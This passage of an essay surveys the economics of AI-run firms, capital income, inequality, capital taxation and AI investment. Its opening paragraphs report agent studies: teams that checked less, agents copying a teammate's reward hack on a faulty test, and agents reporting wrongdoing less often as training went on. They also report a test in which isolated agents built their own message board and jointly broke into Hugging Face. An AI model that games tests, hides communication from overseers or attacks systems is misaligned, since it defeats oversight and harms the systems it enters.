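Patel also claims that a firm of copies would have no conflict between what its workers want and what the firm wants, but recent experiments contradict this. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that teams could act less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have seen in bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. Agents in teams did less checking, and they ignored problems or passed them on more often. Asking them to criticise one another's work didn't reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did.

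Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that honest code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated, but 94 percent did after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

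Central oversight caught nearly all the cheating but didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often cheating would start in a real firm. Cheating also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time.

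Better coordination could make such problems worse. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board. About 700 of them then worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although OpenAI did not want them to.

### What owners would still have to do

Andon Labs signed the lease for the café that the AI Mona runs, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Contracts need someone a court can hold responsible, but filling that role takes very little work. A company with a few human directors could sign for any number of AI-run cafés.

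Supervision could take much more work. Patel expects shareholders to know almost nothing compared with the AI that runs their company, so they would struggle to tell whether it was serving their interests. In Zarov and colleagues' experiments, agents almost always refused to do anything harmful themselves, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report wrongdoing to people as training went on. Owners who can't rely on such reports would have to pay people to check for wrongdoing, or trust other AI to do it.

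### Full automation in growth models

Growth from machines that build more machines requires AI to run firms without people, but the firms don't have to be large. If AI can run a ten-agent firm that trades with others, the economy can double its output by doubling the number of such firms. Poor coordination would make each machine less productive, which would slow growth without ending it. In the AK model with figures close to today's, if better coordination doubled the output from all capital, growth would rise from 1.7 to 8.3 percent a year.

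The need for human supervision matters more because it could limit how many AI agents the economy can use. Suppose one person can supervise 1,000 agents and nothing can replace that person. The economy can then use at most 1,000 agents per worker, however many chips it builds. That would still allow an enormous rise in output, but once the economy reached the limit, further growth would depend on making each agent more productive or having each person supervise more of them. Models that assume full automation leave this limit out.

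No trial so far has shown AI running even a small shop profitably without people. The failures mostly involve poor memory, gullibility and poor checking, which developers are working on, so they aren't good evidence that firms will always need staff. But they suggest that firms will be able to run without people only some time after AI can do each of their tasks. Models that assume both happen at once will therefore tend to predict rapid growth too early.

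## Who would receive the return on capital

Capital's share combines three kinds of income, which often go to different people and which automation would change in different ways. Even if that share rose to 95 percent of all income, the figure wouldn't show who received the money.

The normal return is what a machine or building earns when anyone can build another. Scarcity rent is extra income from something people can't quickly make more of, such as well-placed land, a large power connection or the latest chips. Profit from market power comes from charging more than a product's full cost, including the normal return, because no rival offers anything as good.

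A law firm might pay $100 for a piece of AI work, of which $50 covers electricity and the normal return on the data centre, $20 goes to the owner of the chips because chips are scarce, and $30 goes to the company with the best model. Once chip factories catch up with demand, the chip owner loses the $20. The law firm might then pay $80, or the model's owner might keep charging $100 and collect $50 of it. If a rival later releases an equally good model, the price falls to $50. The owners of the AI then earn only the normal return, even though no person does the work.

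Automation should eventually reduce the rent on chips, because machines that can build chip factories can end a shortage. Rent on land and minerals should rise as more machines increase demand for them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the share of natural resources in world income at about 5 percent. They expect it to approach 100 percent if people eventually fill the planet with solar panels and robot factories, but think it may stay low for a long time.

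Owners of AI models could have a lot of market power or very little. Because copying software costs almost nothing, the owner of a secret model earns a large margin, but anyone can compete once a good model is public.

### When the return stays high

R, the return on capital, falls when the number of machines grows faster than the other inputs they need, which at present are mostly labour. With capital's share at one third and σ at one, doubling the capital stock with the same workforce cuts R by 37 percent. If machines do all the work and land earns 5 percent of income, doubling the machines cuts R by only 3 percent, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by 29 percent. In the AK economy, where machines need no scarce input, R stays the same however much people save. Competition can remove rents and market power there, but the normal return remains high.

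Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) argues that R would probably not stay high enough for capital to take all income. People keep adding capital only while R exceeds the yearly loss of value from wear and obsolescence plus the 3 to 5 percent a year that savers require to wait for their money. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers require 3 percent, R must exceed 33 percent. If R fell to that level, the capital stock would stop growing, and capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

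Obsolescence is a weaker barrier than this suggests, because it comes from newer machines being better or cheaper. A machine that costs $100,000 this year might cost $75,000 next year. At a 33 percent hurdle rate, it has to earn $33,000 if a firm buys it now but only $24,750 if the firm waits. Early buyers lose money, but the amount a machine must earn keeps falling. Accumulation would stop only if the value of what machines produce fell as fast. Land is a more lasting limit, because better technology makes land more productive but can't create much more of it.

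### How inequality could keep growing

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war intervenes. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, when the rich built more factories, they needed more workers to run them, so wages rose and the return on capital fell. This stops happening once machines can replace labour.

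The starting point would already be very unequal. Trammell and Patel give these figures for publicly traded stock that US households owned in 2023:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If all income came from capital and people owned it in these proportions, the average person in the poorest half would get 2 percent of the average income. Unless the government redistributed some income, output per person would have to rise 50-fold before that person's income matched the American average today. Houses make up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, but they wouldn't help them much, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers.

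Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For US income before redistribution it is 0.42. Trammell and Patel suggest it might rise to about 0.95 after full automation even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

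Differences in saving would then widen the gap every year, and faster if the return on capital were higher. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes, and one saves 90 percent of the income from their capital while the other saves 50 percent. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the first is 2.6 times as rich as the second after 50 years. If it earns 20 percent, the first is 33 times as rich.

Differences in returns would add to this. New firms often grow fastest while they are private, when ordinary investors can't buy their shares. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now, partly because outsiders find it hard to value secret technology. AI might make such firms easier to value, or help small savers pool their money, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would close.

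Inequality between countries could last for the same reason. Poor countries have been catching up by combining their own workers with imported machines and methods. If machines can run without workers, a country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it starts with. Selling minerals would bring poor countries little as long as natural resources account for only 5 percent of world income.

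There is stronger reason to expect very high inequality than inequality that grows without limit. Inequality would be very high if most income went to owners of capital and ownership stayed roughly as it is. For it to keep growing, some families or trusts would also have to save more than others for generations, with no heir spending the fortune and no government taking it. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to use trusts that stop heirs from spending, and note that people may live much longer.

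### Taxing capital

To prevent this outcome, Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital. It would have to be global, because investors could easily move automated factories to low-tax countries. Consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 percent a year, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. If it earns 100 percent, this takes less than a year. The low-tax country might then outgrow the countries trying to pressure it.

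Taxing capital would also slow growth more than it does today. Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026) quotes Tom Holden's point that such taxes now lower the level of output, but would lower its growth rate if capital were almost the only input. For example, if capital earns 20 percent after depreciation and owners save four-fifths of that, the economy grows 16 percent a year. A 25 percent tax on capital income, with the revenue spent on consumption, would reduce growth to 12 percent. After 30 years, output would be 30 times its starting level instead of 86 times. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth in order to limit inequality.

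Economic Forces objects that workers would end up paying the tax. Savers who insist on 5 percent after tax will invest less until capital earns enough to give them 5 percent again, and less capital means lower wages. In the standard formula with capital's share at one third, 5 percent depreciation and output of 100, a 50 percent tax on the net return eventually reduces the capital stock by 46 percent and output to 82. Total wages fall by 12 and the tax raises 9, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of the revenue.

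This is a good reason not to rely on such a tax while most income still comes from work, but it applies much less after full automation. In the AK economy, technology sets the return before tax, so owners can't raise it by saving less. They bear the tax themselves, and it slows growth. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they are describing different periods, and a tax that makes sense at the end of the transition could do harm at the beginning.

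Other taxes would discourage investment less. A tax on land wouldn't reduce the amount of land, but Trammell and Patel note that it could raise at most what landowners earn from it, which is a few percent of income. Taxing large inheritances more heavily would probably discourage saving less than taxing the living would, since about half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. Marginal Revolution suggests taxing homes in good locations and luxuries such as yachts and paintings.

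A flat tax on all consumption would give everyone an equal share of the revenue without discouraging saving in the AK economy, because spending would be taxed at the same rate now or later. But Trammell and Patel point out in a note added to their essay that capital ownership would still become ever more concentrated, which worries them because of the political power that goes with it.

### When the profit goes abroad

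The right tax also depends on which kind of capital income lasts. In Trammell and Patel's argument, the normal return lasts. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy where income from market power lasts instead. It simulates 2,000 people as robots and AI take over nearly all tasks. People and machines remain complements in each kind of work, so the return on robots and computers falls as these machines become more numerous. But the owner of the AI model keeps charging for its use, and the fees amount to about an eighth of all output.

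Wossnig compares a country that owns the AI, such as the US, with one that pays a foreign owner a fee to use it, such as the UK. Corporate tax collects little of this fee because it leaves the country as a business expense. Taxes on robots, computing or tokens (the small chunks of text by which AI companies charge) also miss most of it. A levy on AI revenue earned in the country would reach the fee, as would a tax on the payment when it crosses the border. Without either, foreigners gradually buy up about 70 percent of the country's capital, or almost all of it if the fee grows to a quarter of output or more.

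When residents own the AI, a wealth tax reduces wealth inequality more than an income tax does in the simulation. The Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.63 in the long run without taxes, 0.15 with a 2 percent annual wealth tax, and 0.58 with an income tax and a universal basic income. The simulation includes tax avoidance and some movement of capital abroad. But it also lets the state take shares at their accounting value without disturbing the market, which Wossnig admits makes the effect too large. The state also ends up owning most of the capital, so the Gini coefficient covers only the wealth that remains privately owned.

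Wossnig assumes that the fee is a quarter of the value of cognitive work and calls the figure illustrative. If several companies offered equally good models, competition would reduce both the fee and the foreign-ownership problem. The simulation is therefore more useful for showing which taxes would reach an AI monopoly's profit than for predicting its size.

### Who would buy the output

If nearly all income goes to owners, firms might have too few customers. Imas illustrates this in Ghosts of Electricity with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to picking coconuts and may be better off, because fish is now cheap. When machines take over picking too, the workers earn nothing, and each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items although its machines could produce 10,000.

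A numerical version shows how large the effect could be. Output depends on how much people spend:

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

In a simple example, workers spend 90 percent of any extra income and owners spend 20 percent. When labour earns 60 percent of income, the average share spent is 62 percent, and baseline spending of 38 gives output of 100. If labour's share falls to 5 percent, the average drops to 23.5 percent. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending to 40, but output still falls to 52.

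This version leaves out investment. If the island's owners used their idle machines to build boats, houses or better machines, they would be buying output, just as they would by eating more fish. Once investment is included in Imas's example, it would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep output at 100. Such a high share would be extraordinary today, but Binder's projections of an industrial explosion assume saving on a similar scale.

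Whether owners would invest so much depends on R, the return on capital. In Imas's example, excess saving has to push interest rates down until enough projects look worthwhile, and if rates can't fall far enough, output falls instead. But if machines can multiply without diminishing returns, R stays high and owners have plenty of reason to invest. A lasting collapse in demand and the most extreme growth in inequality therefore can't fully occur at the same time, because the first requires a low return on capital and the second a high one.

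For growth to turn negative, owners would also have to stop wanting new things. In his June interview with Patel, Trammell argued that the people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth. Their preferences, such as building data centres or exploring space, would then shape demand far more than those of people who already have enough. Imas also considers negative growth unlikely, partly because governments would probably respond before it happened.

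A fall in saving could also shrink output, though more slowly. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers young people's wages, so they save less and the capital stock declines. People who already own capital gain, but later generations lose. This could happen only while the economy still depends on workers' savings, which it would no longer do after what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway.

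A recession could still happen during the transition, because layoffs can cut spending within weeks, while a new factory or power station takes years to plan and build.

### What investors are paying for

Companies are already investing as if AI capital will earn high returns. The five largest operators of data centres spent roughly $380 billion on capital investment in 2025. Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, in a paper summarised by Windfall Trust, estimate that this will rise to $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, or about 19 percent of US private fixed investment. If companies keep building until one more data centre would add no profit, spending on this scale implies that they expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by 170 percent.

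Wossnig assumes that AI data centres lose 18 percent of their value a year. To cover that loss and earn a normal return of 5 percent, the $755 billion of spending would have to bring in about $174 billion in its first year, after electricity and other running costs. The companies could be wrong about demand. They might also build too much on purpose, because each fears that a rival will take the whole market.

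The valuations of AI labs also assume high future profits. Wossnig wrote in June that the leading labs were losing money and didn't expect to be consistently profitable until about 2029 or 2030. A simple formula shows how much profit a valuation requires:

value = yearly profit / (return investors want − growth of profit)

Suppose investors value a lab at $1 trillion and want a return of 10 percent a year. The lab has to make $100 billion a year if they expect profit to stay constant, but only $50 billion in the first year if they expect profit to grow 5 percent a year for ever. A lab's price can therefore halve or double when investors change their minds about growth, even if its current profit stays the same.

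The profit from AI could go to chipmakers, data-centre owners, AI labs or their customers, and high valuations don't show which of them will keep it. A lab's spending on computing is income for the data-centre owner, whose spending on chips is income for the chipmaker. Investors can bid up all of these companies at once because they don't yet know which will have the strongest position. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, said at Davos that AI's early gains were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure, as Fortune reported, but early gains may not last.

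Wossnig expects labs to keep the profit, because anyone can rent similar computing power but few companies have a leading model and a trusted brand. However, Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who traded the goods that trains carried, rather than to the railways' engineers or owners. If labs compete fiercely, their shares could do badly even if AI transforms the economy.

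Uncertainty about which companies will profit complicates plans to give everyone a stake in AI. Imas prefers shares to a monthly government payment, because a payment would make people depend on whoever is in power. But a fund that held shares only in AI labs could lose its value if the profit went to a robot maker instead. Trammell suggests that governments could raise money with a broad tax, buy shares and hand them out. Buying shares in the whole market would avoid the need to pick companies, but it would miss firms that stay private.
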